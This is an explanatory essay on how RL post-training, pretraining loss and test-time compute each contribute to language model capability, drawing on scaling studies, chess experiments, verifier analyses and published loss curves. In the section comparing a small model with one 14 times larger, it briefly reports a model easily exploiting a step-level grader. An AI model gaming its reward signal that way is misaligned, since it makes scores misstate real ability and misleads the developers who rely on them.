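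According to a blog summary, also called *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), the base model caught up at large k on single functions and, to a lesser extent, on pairs. The RL-trained model stayed well ahead on three or more nested functions. Yuan and colleagues think many of the negative results come from testing on problems the base model could already solve fairly often.

Other experiments suggest that RL doesn't teach composition reliably. *OMEGA* (2025) found that models trained by RL on separate mathematical skills could rarely combine them, which fits the failure on single functions. *Select and Improve* (2026) is harder to reconcile with Yuan and colleagues' findings, because its models practised composed problems during RL and still did not improve unless earlier fine-tuning had included some simple compositions.

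When the training works, it can make up for a fair difference in model size. *Composition-RL* (2026) describes training models with RL on pairs of problems, where the second problem needs the answer to the first, and then testing them on chains of three. A 4-billion-parameter model scored 69% after this training, compared with 40% after ordinary RL. That nearly matched a 14-billion-parameter model trained with ordinary RL, which scored 70%. The larger model scored 80% when it was also trained on pairs.

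### A shortcut the base model almost never writes

In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) pretrained a small model on an artificial grammar so that they could check every step. The grammar's rules replace a symbol with a string, or the reverse. In the RL task, the model had to shrink a long string to a single symbol using at most 256 tokens. The harder problems need too many ordinary steps to fit within that limit, so the model has to find shortcuts. For example, if "ae" shrinks to "c" and "bc" shrinks to "a", then "bae" can shrink directly to "a".

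On the two hardest levels, the pretrained model solved none of the test problems in 1,024 attempts, while the RL-trained model could solve them within 16. During RL, the model first got better at ordinary steps and only later began to write valid shortcuts, which it then reused. Abdulsalam and colleagues also trained a copy of the model to imitate its own successful attempts. That copy improved faster at first, then stalled, because it also learned the invalid steps in some of those attempts. RL compares successes with failures on the same problem, so it suppresses steps that appear mostly in failures.

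They repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B, a pretrained language model, on simplifying logic circuits. After RL, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 problems at each of four levels of difficulty, with 16 attempts per problem. The starting model rarely solved any of these in 1,024 attempts. The trained model also applied a shortcut it had never needed in training, and did so correctly in seven of nine circuits.

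The problems in both tasks are hard because of the token limit, so the model learned through RL a more compact way to do something it could in principle do step by step. That is a modest kind of discovery, but a lot of human expertise works the same way, since mathematicians don't re-prove a lemma every time they use it.

The compounding formula helps to reconcile these results with sharpening. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the base model gets each step right 30% of the time. It then solves the whole problem about once in 170,000 attempts, so 1,024 samples will almost certainly all fail. If RL raises the success rate on each step to 90%, the model solves the problem 35% of the time. RL has only sharpened steps the model could already do, but in practice the model has gained the ability to solve the problem.

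RL can't teach a model this directly from the ten-step problem, because the model would almost never succeed and be rewarded. RL has to strengthen the steps on shorter problems first. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports a similar finding from controlled experiments, in which pass@128 rose only when pretraining had left room for improvement and the RL problems were hard for the model but not out of reach.

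### Longer training and different starting points

The case for discovery also rests on longer training runs. NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* says that its earlier method, ProRL, continued RL for many more steps and widened the range of problems models could solve. After thousands of steps, the gains shrank and performance sometimes got worse. Yang's sample includes the second version of ProRL, whose gain on physics at its training limit was again entirely in finishing. Longer training may therefore widen a model's reach in some domains, but the evidence is mixed, and adding steps alone doesn't keep improving performance.

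*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports a more dramatic result on some families of artificial programming problems. The pretrained models failed in all of a large number of attempts. Under RL, the reward stayed near zero for a long time, and then accuracy rose sharply to almost 100%. A researcher who stopped the run before that rise would have concluded that RL couldn't teach the task.

*KARL* (2026) found that an RL-trained search agent's best of two attempts beat the base model's best of 16. That is a large gain, but Yue and colleagues often saw base models overtake RL-trained ones only after many more than 16 attempts.

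The effect of RL also depends on the model it starts from. *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* found that RL only sharpened a model that had already learned from worked solutions to the same questions. When RL started directly from a pretraining checkpoint, it also improved pass@32. Training on worked solutions first may therefore produce some of the gain that people would otherwise credit to RL.

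### Why RL helps after next-token prediction

Even pure sharpening can turn a useless model into a reliable one. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025) shows why with the parity task, which asks whether the number of ones in a string of bits is even. In the training data, a fraction p of the examples work through the string one bit at a time, and the rest give only the answer.

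The model soon learns the long method. Learning to give the answer directly is extremely hard, so its short answers remain guesses, which are right half the time. Next-token prediction also trains the model to match the mix of long and short answers in its training data, so it uses the long method with probability p and guesses otherwise. Its accuracy when sampled is therefore (1 + p)/2, or 62.5% if p is 0.25.

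The model looks even worse under greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. Half of the short answers begin with the same token as the long one, so after that token the relative odds are p for continuing and (1 − p)/2 for stopping. If p is below one third, stopping is more probable, so the model always guesses and scores 50%.

Now reward correct answers. All the long attempts are right but only half the short ones are, so each round of training on the successes doubles the odds of the long method:

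p (next round) = 2p / (1 + p)

If p starts at 0.25, it reaches 0.4 after one round, and greedy accuracy jumps from 50% to 100%. If p starts at 0.01, the jump in accuracy takes six rounds. Tsilivis and colleagues proved a version of this result for a simplified model and saw the same pattern in transformers. The trained models' answers also got longer, as they do in real reasoning models.

This is a clear case of drawing out, because the pretrained model already contained the method. But next-token training alone hadn't made the model usable after about ten million examples. Tsilivis and colleagues note that the limit was the number of examples, not parameters, since even a small, shallow transformer can compute parity. They found similar behaviour when a small model multiplied five-digit numbers. In their hardest case, with seven-digit numbers and worked examples in only 10% of the data,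 the model never learned the long method in pretraining, so RL had nothing to amplify.

*The Coverage Principle* (2025) shows that post-training can succeed only if the pretrained model has enough coverage, which is roughly how much probability it gives to good responses. Next-token prediction improves coverage as a side effect, faster than it lowers the loss. Pretraining loss can therefore be a poor guide to how well a model will do after RL, at least in theory.

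### Chess from pretraining to RL

To measure how the two stages interact, researchers need to vary both, which is very expensive with ordinary language models. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, used chess instead. They trained models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, in the same three stages that developers use for reasoning models:

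1. In pretraining, a model predicted the next token in records of human games. The full collection had 54 billion tokens, with four tokens to a move.
2. In supervised fine-tuning, it learned to write out several possible continuations of a chess puzzle before choosing one. These lines of play served as its chain of thought, with no words in them.
3. In RL, it attempted puzzles and got a reward only if every move matched the solution.

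For the main comparison, they ran RL on 36 combinations of model size and amount of pretraining, using models with 20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters. They summarise the results in one formula:

R = f(L) + g(N, T) · (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C_ref)

R is the share of puzzles solved in one attempt, L is the pretraining loss, N is the number of parameters, T is the number of pretraining tokens, and C is the compute used for RL. C_ref is a fixed reference amount of RL compute, 10²⁰ FLOP. The function f gives the score at C_ref, and g gives the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute.

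Lower pretraining loss went with a higher score after RL, and the relation tightened as RL compute grew, with the rank correlation strengthening from −0.93 to −0.99. In this setting, at least, loss was a good guide. The gain from RL depended more on text than on size. In fits that each left out one model size, ten times the text added 1.6 to 1.9 percentage points to the gain from every tenfold increase in RL compute, while ten times the parameters added 0.4 to 1.4. (A larger model also has a lower loss, so size helps through f as well.)

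When Shen and colleagues predicted each run from the other 35, the typical error was about two percentage points. When they left out all the runs of the largest model, the error for that model was nearly five points. The formula works better for predicting runs within the range of model sizes it was fitted to than for predicting larger models.

They also worked out how to divide a fixed compute budget between pretraining and RL. With little compute, nearly all of it should go to pretraining, because RL on a weak model achieves little. For the 20-million-parameter model, the best share for RL rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. The fitted formula gives a best share of about 20% for 50 million parameters and 28% for 680 million. Scores change little near the optimum, so the exact shares matter less than the upward trend.

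Those figures are for pass@1. On pass@16, RL barely improved the larger models and sometimes made them slightly worse, while more pretraining often helped. So a developer who can check many attempts and keep the best should put more into pretraining than one who needs the first answer to be right.

### Easy puzzles and hard puzzles

Shen and colleagues also used chess to see how RL changed the probability of each legal move. On easy puzzles, RL mostly made correct moves more likely when they were already among the model's top three. On hard puzzles, it more often raised correct moves from a probability below 5% into the top three. It also more often strengthened a wrong first choice while the correct move stayed outside the top three. The first of these effects on hard puzzles raises pass@k and the second lowers it, which helps to explain why pass@k barely changed.

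A model will still sometimes play a move that it gives a probability of just under 5%. If the probability is 4%, the model will play the move at least once in 16 attempts about half the time. But if a puzzle needs three such moves in a row, the model will solve it only about once in 16,000 attempts. RL can therefore find solutions that the earlier model would almost never have completed, even though that model could already play each move. RL did less to help models look further ahead. The trained models considered more alternatives but not longer lines, and still struggled with continuations of more than five moves.

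To see whether the pattern holds outside chess, Shen and colleagues pretrained a 1-billion-parameter language model on mostly mathematical text. They took 14 checkpoints between 10 and 200 billion tokens and gave each the same fine-tuning and RL. Checkpoints with lower loss again scored higher after RL, and those trained on more text improved faster. This supports the findings about the amount of training text, but it can't confirm those about model size because all the checkpoints had the same number of parameters.

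### Why the straight line cannot go on

In the chess formula, every tenfold increase in RL compute adds the same number of percentage points, so the formula can't hold indefinitely. If a hypothetical model solved 40% of puzzles at 10²⁰ FLOP and gained eight points per tenfold increase, it would solve 104% at 10²⁸ FLOP.

Shen and colleagues know this, and treat the line as a local approximation to the S-shaped curve that Khatri and colleagues fitted to RL on a fixed model. If R₀ is the score before RL, A the ceiling and γ the steepness of the curve, the slope at a score of R is:

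slope ≈ 2.3γ · (R − R₀) · (A − R) / (A − R₀)

The curve's slope is close to zero at the start, greatest halfway up and close to zero again near the ceiling. Most of the runs covered only the early part of the curve, before it levels off, where a straight line is a reasonable approximation. On the easiest puzzles, the strongest models were already near the ceiling, so their slopes were misleadingly small.

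The ceiling can also be far below 100%. Only the 20-million-parameter models were trained long enough to estimate their ceilings, which ranged from 12% to 47% depending on pretraining. A straight-line extrapolation would overshoot those ceilings long before it passed 100%. RL compute in the study also stopped at about 10²⁰ FLOP, less than a thirty-thousandth of the compute used to pretrain DeepSeek-V3.

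### Pretraining and RL as complements

Those ceilings followed pretraining loss closely: the lower the loss, the higher the score that RL could eventually reach. That supports the view that pretraining sets the limit for RL, but the limit moves, and all of these models had the same number of parameters. What raised it was more text. "Pretraining sets the ceiling" is therefore a weaker claim than "model size sets the ceiling", and only the weaker one has good support here. (Chess may flatter text a little, because loss fell faster with added data than it does in ordinary language.)

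Extra RL compute also improves a model more when its pretraining is better, so extra pretraining is more useful to a developer who plans to do a lot of RL. Tan and colleagues found something similar for size, with larger models using RL compute more efficiently to reduce errors. The amount of supervision that can replace a given amount of pretraining varies with the budget, because the value of each depends on how much of the other the developer already has.

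The arrangement of the pretraining data can matter as much as the amount. Abdulsalam and colleagues pretrained two models on data with about the same share of shrinking steps, but the steps came in long chains for one model and were more scattered for the other. RL then produced shortcuts much more readily in the model trained on the chains. A developer whose RL run has stalled could therefore try better-organised text, problems closer to the edge of the model's ability, or rewards for partial progress before paying for more parameters.

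## Can longer thinking, repeated attempts and decomposition stand in for a larger model?

Instead of using a larger or better-trained model, a user can use more computation on each problem by letting the model produce a longer chain of thought, sampling many attempts and keeping one, or splitting the problem among several calls. Researchers call this inference scaling or test-time compute. A longer chain of thought helps only if training has taught the model to use it. Repeated attempts help only if someone can pick out a correct one, and splitting helps only if someone can specify the parts separately.

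The number of tokens models generate per task has grown much faster than model size. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord estimates that over the seven years of METR's time-horizon record, parameters grew about 4,000-fold and tokens generated per task grew about 100,000-fold. Under the compounding-error derivation, size alone would have had to grow about a billionfold to explain nearly the same record.

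### Longer chains of thought

A language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token. The essay *On the future of language models* gives the example of dividing a 352-digit number by a 219-digit one and stating the remainder. Even a very strong model would almost certainly fail to do this in one step. Long division breaks the problem into small steps, and a chain of thought gives the model somewhere to write them down.

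Models need training to make good use of that space. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), Ord compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model, with the earlier Sonnet that he assumed was its base. He estimated how much better the reasoning model was when it wrote no more than the base model did, and how much it gained from writing more, in one case up to 30 times as much:

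| Benchmark | Gain at equal length (points) | Further gain from longer thinking (points) | Share from longer thinking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH, hardest level | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

The user pays for the longer chains every time, so this describes the spending well, but it doesn't adequately explain the causes because the model learned to use those chains through RL.

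Thinking longer also has diminishing returns. On many benchmarks, each further percentage point requires multiplying the compute, as Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* explains. Even so, more thinking can raise scores further than a proportional increase in RL. In OpenAI's launch charts for o1, its first reasoning model, 100 times more thinking raised the AIME score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more RL raised it from about 33% to 66%. Ord infers that RL would need 10,000 times more compute to match the gain from thinking. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) urges caution about that figure, since OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axes and RL methods have probably improved a lot since.

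Developers now let users choose how long a model thinks by changing an effort setting. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family came in three sizes, each with five or six settings (Raschka, 2026, *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*). According to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, going from "medium" to "high" raised scores on most of the coding and knowledge-work tests that Anthropic tracks. Above "high", gains were uneven. The next level raised scores on Anthropic's internal coding tests only slightly and used many more tokens. Anthropic recommends "max" mainly for open-ended problems such as scientific discovery and mathematics.

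According to the same guide, Fable 5.2 at its "low" setting performs close to the previous version, Fable 5.1, at higher settings. Whatever Anthropic changed therefore replaced a good deal of thinking.

Extra effort may not improve results on easy work. Saxton (2026), in *Effort is not a difficulty setting*, ran one mid-tier model 18 times on two small tasks at low, medium and high effort. Every run got full marks, and the high setting just took longer.

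### Many attempts and one check

Suppose a model solves a problem 5% of the time. The chance that 60 independent attempts all fail is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%, so the model succeeds at least once about 95% of the time. But about 57 of the 60 answers will be wrong, and the user still has to choose which one to submit.

A check that accepts every right answer but also 5% of wrong ones would pass the three right answers and, on average, about three wrong ones. Picking at random among those would give a right answer about half the time.

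Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the exact formula. If p is the chance that an attempt is right and f the chance that the check accepts a wrong answer, then with a check that never rejects a right one:

success = (p/s) · (1 − (1 − s)^N), where s = p + f(1 − p)

Here N is the number of attempts and s is the chance that the check accepts any given attempt. The second factor is the chance that something gets through, and it approaches 1 as N grows. The first, p/s, is the share of accepted answers that are right, and no number of attempts can raise success above it. For p = 5%:

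| Attempts | Perfect check | Check accepts 1% of wrong answers | Check accepts 5% of wrong answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 39% | 33% |
| 60 | 95% | 82% | 51% |
| 1,000 | About 100% | 84% | 51% |

Harder problems need stricter checks. If the model is right only 0.5% of the time, a check that accepts 5% of wrong answers limits success to 9%. To reach 50%, the check must accept only about 0.5% of wrong answers, matching the rate at which the model is right.

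A check that rejects good answers does less harm than one that accepts wrong answers, because the user can keep sampling until a good answer passes. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) makes this point and notes that unit tests and language-model judges both accept wrong solutions. Iyengar found on three coding benchmarks that tests accept a larger share of the wrong programs written by stronger models.

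Repeated attempts can help a lot when there is a good way to check the answers. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) sampled an open model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, on a benchmark of real software repairs. The model solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt and 56% with 250, when the best single-attempt system solved 43%. Most of the gain is lost if there is no good way to pick out the correct answers. Iyengar reports that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model eventually produced a right answer to 98% of the problems on a contest mathematics benchmark, but taking its most common answer got only about 43% right.

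Real attempts also aren't independent. The same Llama model solved the average problem 27% of the time. If all problems were equally hard, it would solve 96% of them within ten attempts. It actually solved 61%, because it almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. Adding a second model helped less than hoped, since it tended to fail on the same problems. Language-model judges also make the same mistakes as each other. On one test, a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of eight judges, and in such cases adding more judges can make the final choice worse.

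More attempts also don't eliminate false positives, which are right answers reached by bad reasoning. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared automatic marking with marking by hand. The automatic scores were higher no matter how many attempts the model had, and false positives were more common on harder tests.

### A small model against one 14 times larger

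Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective*, ran the classic comparison between heavier use of a small model and a larger one. They took a Google model, PaLM 2-S*, and 500 problems from the MATH benchmark. Because models of the time were poor at correcting themselves, they fine-tuned one to revise its own answers and trained a grader to score individual steps. (They first tried the step labels from Lightman and colleagues, but their model easily exploited a grader trained on those, perhaps because the labelled solutions came from GPT-4.)

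The researchers sorted the problems into five levels of difficulty by how often the model solved them in 2,048 attempts. On easy problems, the model did best by revising one answer repeatedly. Harder problems needed a mix of revisions and fresh starts. Choosing the mix by difficulty matched or beat plain repeated sampling with as little as a quarter of the computation.

For the comparison with the larger model, they fixed the total compute for training and use together. A model M times larger costs M times as much to train on the same text and M times as much per token to run. The small model can put everything it saves into thinking, so it gets this many times its normal computation per answer:

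M + 3(M − 1)/R

R is the number of tokens the model will generate in use, divided by the number it saw in pretraining. With M = 14, the small model gets about 258 times its normal computation if R is 0.16, 63 times if R is 0.79, and only 16 times if R is 22. A popular model has a high R, so little of the saved training compute is available for each answer.

The small model generally won on easy and medium problems, and on some hard ones when R was low. The larger model tended to win on hard problems and under heavy use (high R). Extra computation barely helped the small model on the hardest level. It made up for a factor of 14 in size mainly on problems the small model could already solve sometimes.

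The design also favoured the small model. The larger one gave a single answer with no extra thinking and was trained on no more text than the small one, although the Chinchilla results suggest that training text should increase with model size. Snell and colleagues did not count the compute used to estimate how hard each problem was.

Later work reports larger gains. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports that a 1-billion-parameter model beat a 405-billion-parameter one on MATH-500 by using a well-chosen search method, guided by a grader that scored each reasoning step. It also reports that a 7-billion-parameter model beat both o1 and DeepSeek-R1 on two mathematics tests. The first result spans a 400-fold difference in size, far more than smaller models overcame in any of the training comparisons. But the problems had short answers and came from a subject where good graders exist,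 and the best search method depended on the model, the grader and the difficulty of the problem.

No single way of using extra compute seems to work best in every case. In *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) tested eight open models with 7 to 235 billion parameters. No method was always best, although the best available result kept improving with more compute. Iyengar found that every fixed rule for dividing a budget between attempts and checks lost at least 2.5 points in some setting, while planning from a small set of labelled examples came within 0.8 points of the best possible choice.

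### Splitting the work

Christiano's case for building agents from weaker models relied on splitting tasks into small pieces. Under the compounding formula, splitting alone doesn't raise the success rate. If a task has ten parts and the model gets each one right 80% of the time, it completes the whole task 11% of the time, whether one call does all ten parts or ten calls do one each.

With a reliable check after every part and up to three attempts at each, each part succeeds 99.2% of the time and the whole task 92%, for about a quarter more work than a single pass. With a check only at the end, reaching 92% would take up to 23 attempts at the whole task. Checking each part takes much less work because one mistake no longer means redoing the nine parts that were right.

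Decomposition requires that someone can say what each part should produce before the others are finished. *On the future of language models* adds that each model call needs the right context for its part. Software with clear interfaces meets these conditions fairly well, but an argument whose third step depends on an odd detail in the first may not.

There is little direct evidence that teams of agents can replace a larger model. Iyengar cites studies in which results depended on how many agents there were, how different they were and how the surrounding software organised them. Raschka expected GPT-5.6's "Ultra" setting, which uses four subagents, to score about the same as the ordinary maximum setting but finish sooner. Anthropic warns that Fable 5.2 sometimes starts more subagents than a task needs. For now, there is a better case that decomposition saves time than that it can substitute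 for size.

### Is the spending sustainable?

If recent progress came from spending ever more on each task, it could stop when AI labour became as expensive as human labour. Ord tested this with a METR chart of time horizon against cost. He divided the cost of reaching a given horizon by its length to get an hourly rate. The models' lowest rates ranged from 40 cents an hour for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for OpenAI's o3, compared with $120 for a human engineer. Rates were much higher near the limit of what each model could do. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, and o3 reached $350 an hour.

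Ord called this "moderate evidence" that hourly costs were rising exponentially. He also pointed out that the chart covered few models and that METR had estimated the costs of OpenAI's newer models from the prices of an older model.

Greenblatt (2026), of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, replied in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* that bigger jobs naturally cost more. If a model does a one-hour task for $2 and an eight-hour task for $16, its bill rises eightfold, but an engineer at $120 an hour would cost 60 times as much in both cases. Spending is unsustainable only if it rises as a share of the human cost. Greenblatt suspected that most progress in 2025 hadn't required such a rise, though he thought gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad probably had. His charts used made-up numbers, so they can't show how much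 of the progress depended on it.

A follow-up on Redwood Research's blog used METR's records of individual runs. Successful runs on tasks near the 50% horizon cost about 3% of what a person would, with no upward trend across successive models. Even with spending capped at 1/32 of the human cost, time horizons doubled about every three months. According to the follow-up, Ord's rates were too high because he divided a budget large enough for the longest tasks a model solved by the model's much shorter 50% horizon.

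The follow-up has its own bias because it counts only successful runs, which are probably cheaper than failed ones. Including failures raised the cost for some reasoning models. Still, this bias affects the level of costs more than the trend, and Ord's objection depends on the trend.

Newer models can also reach the same score at lower cost. Epoch AI compared two models that scored about 27% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark. In April 2025, o4-mini used 43 million output tokens. In December, GPT-5.2 used 5 million, at about a third of the total cost. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the cost of a fixed level of capability falls five- to tenfold a year, although benchmarks may overstate the ability of small distilled models, which tend to be more brittle.

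The best performance is still expensive. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* ranks that model first on an index of nine benchmarks, with a score of 65. Each task cost $26.54 and took 44 minutes.

### More tokens or more parameters?

The earlier example was a model that solves a problem 5% of the time. If step errors fall with size at the default exponent of 0.34, a model 14 times larger solves the same problem about 29% of the time. The number of attempts the smaller model gets for the same money depends on how price rises with size. Computation per token rises in proportion to size, but Iyengar suggests that prices rise more slowly, roughly as size to the power 0.7.

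| How cost rises with size | Small-model attempts for the price of one large-model answer | Success with a perfect check | Success if the check accepts 5% of wrong answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In proportion | 14 | 51% | 39% |
| As size to the power 0.7 | 6 | 26% | 24% |

So the smaller model wins on computation and narrowly loses on price. Without a check it loses badly either way. At the exponent for summing long lists, 0.69, the larger model would succeed 62% of the time and win every comparison in the table. (This leaves out the cost of training the larger model, which matters less the more people use it.)

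These sums are based on both models writing answers of the same length, but a more expensive model can save money by writing less. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra cost 2.5 times as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Astra used a third as many tokens as Sol on coding tasks, so it cost about the same per task, and it scored two points higher. On the broader index, the two models scored the same, but Astra cost more because it didn't save enough tokens to offset its higher price.

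By November the cheaper line had caught up on the broader index, where GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Most of the saving came from Sol's price per token, which was a fifth of Astra's. We would expect this result if better training had let a smaller model do the same work, but OpenAI hasn't published either model's size.

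## Which has driven progress at the leading laboratories?

OpenAI and Anthropic keep the sizes of their models secret, so outsiders can't plot performance against parameters. In November and December 2026, however, both companies published pretraining loss figures, OpenAI for 13 models and Anthropic for a series going back to the first Claude. Developers measure this loss before any RL, so comparing it with a capability index gives a rough idea of how much the laboratories gained from better pretraining and how much afterwards.

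### Two loss curves

OpenAI tests its models on code from its own unpublished repository. The secrecy matters because a model that has memorised the test text looks better at prediction than it is. According to *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on remarks by OpenAI staff, they consider this code their best held-out test and joke that "a model is its monorepo loss". (The monorepo is the single repository that holds the company's code.)

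The last column below converts each loss into the probability that the model typically gave to the correct next token (the geometric mean, e^−loss).

| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 42% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 47% |
| Internal model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 48% |

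The first two losses are in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The others are in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, had about the same loss as GPT-4.5, so more than half of the improvement since GPT-3.5 came in the following seven months.

Pachocki thinks this curve explains most of the rest. He writes that the many techniques AI developers use are "mostly *harnessing* the intelligence" that comes from training a model to predict a very large body of text. He ties particular losses to particular abilities. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* that OpenAI had the fluent conversation behind the first ChatGPT at a loss of 0.99, and that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative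 abilities between 0.70 and 0.68.

However, the losses were matched to abilities after the fact. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. A model that does groundbreaking mathematics at a loss of 0.76 has also had far more RL than one at 0.91, so RL could explain the order in which abilities appeared just as well.

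Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied with Anthropic's own figures. He calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he stresses that it doesn't depend on RL at all. 机器之心 gives these values, with scores on the AECI, Anthropic's capability index:

| Anthropic model | Date | Loss | AECI |
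| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 | |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 2024 | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 | |
| Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
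| Fable 5.2 | 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model | August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Internal model | September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Internal model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Anthropic's much lower losses don't show that its models predict text better than OpenAI's. Each company tests on its own code, so only the slopes of the two curves are comparable, as oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) explains. According to *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), Anthropic's tokenizer also cuts text into many more tokens per word, which lowers the loss per token. Suppose two models predict a short program equally well, each with negative log probabilities that add up to 30. The loss per token is 1.0 if the tokenizer cuts the program into 30 tokens, but 0.75 if it cuts the program into 40.

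### What better training did for the same base

Kaplan's best evidence against relying on loss alone comes from four OpenAI models. Their AECI scores are Anthropic's measurements, and oaoage and 机器之心 report the same values:

| Model | Loss | AECI | Trained to reason at length? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | No |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | Yes |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | Yes |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | No |

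From GPT-4o to o3, the index rose by 22 points while the loss barely changed. From GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, the index rose by 10 points and the loss fell by 0.028. So reasoning training on a similar base raised the index about twice as much as a better base without reasoning training. The three Claude Sonnet models show the same pattern on a smaller scale, with a gain of 10.5 points in eight months at a constant loss.

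These comparisons aren't controlled experiments. o3 came out almost a year after GPT-4o, and its developers had better data and methods for every stage after pretraining. o3 also writes a long chain of thought before it answers, so some of the 22 points come from extra computation at the time of use. Ord attributed most of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gain on three benchmarks to longer thinking. GPT-4.5 was newer than GPT-4o as well as larger, and its ordinary post-training had presumably improved, so some of its 10 points may come from something other than its base model.

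Equal losses don't guarantee that two models share a base either. Kaplan lists several ways a developer could make loss look worse without weakening the finished model, such as changing how the learning rate falls at the end of training. His concern is with using loss as a legal or voluntary limit, but the same changes could also give two different models equal losses. A shared base is still the simplest explanation for GPT-4o and o1, whose losses agree to the third decimal place.

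An index also hides differences between kinds of work. GPT-4.5 scores four points above Claude 3.6 Sonnet on the AECI. But in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch AI's Josh You says he believes OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than that smaller model and saw this as "a big disaster". For a company that wanted to automate programming, GPT-4.5's extra size brought even less benefit than the index suggests.

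### The missing combination

The table has no model with both GPT-4.5's loss and o3's training. GPT-5.5 comes close, because its loss is similar to GPT-4.5's and it can reason at length. If the two gains added up, a model with both would score about 159 on the AECI (127 + 22 + 10).

Epoch AI gives GPT-5.5 Pro a score of 161.7 on its own index, the ECI, which diverges from the AECI at the top. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 on both, while Fable 5 scores 162.5 on the ECI and 169.9 on the AECI. Rescaling the ECI linearly to match the AECI for those two models gives a very rough AECI of 169 for GPT-5.5 Pro.

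That is ten points above the simple sum. The excess may come from further improvements in training since o3, rather than from a better base and better reasoning training multiplying each other's effects. GPT-5.2, from December 2025, had about the same loss as GPT-4, according to Don't Worry About the Vase. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 155.1 on the ECI, or about 161 on the AECI by the same conversion. Models with roughly GPT-4's loss had therefore gone from 127 to about 161, and the gain from better training had grown from 22 points at o3 to about 34.

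Going from GPT-5.2 Pro to GPT-5.5 Pro then added about eight more points. The loss fell from around GPT-4's level to around GPT-4.5's, about the same drop that accompanied GPT-4.5's 10-point gain. This suggests that the gains from the two sources of progress are roughly additive. But the eight points also include more than four months of other improvements. OpenAI's best ECI score rose by 5.1 in the four months before GPT-5.2 Pro and by 6.6 in the four and a half months after it. The better base may have contributed only the 1.5-point difference between those rises, which is smaller than the margin of error of about three points on each score.

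The conversion is crude because it depends on only two Claude models, and Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration, which probably inflates Fable 5's AECI score and stretches the scale too far. Even with the raw ECI scores, most of the progress between GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 came with little help from lower loss. Don't Worry About the Vase likewise attributes almost all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 to post-training and the shift to reasoning models, with GPT-4.5 as the exception.

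Pachocki could accept all of these numbers. If later training harnesses what pretraining built, then o3 is GPT-4o with 22 points of previously unused ability put to use. Loss and index scores can't show whether RL created that ability or drew it out. For a laboratory deciding what to pay for, the practical result is the same, since it gained 22 points from a base it could already build.

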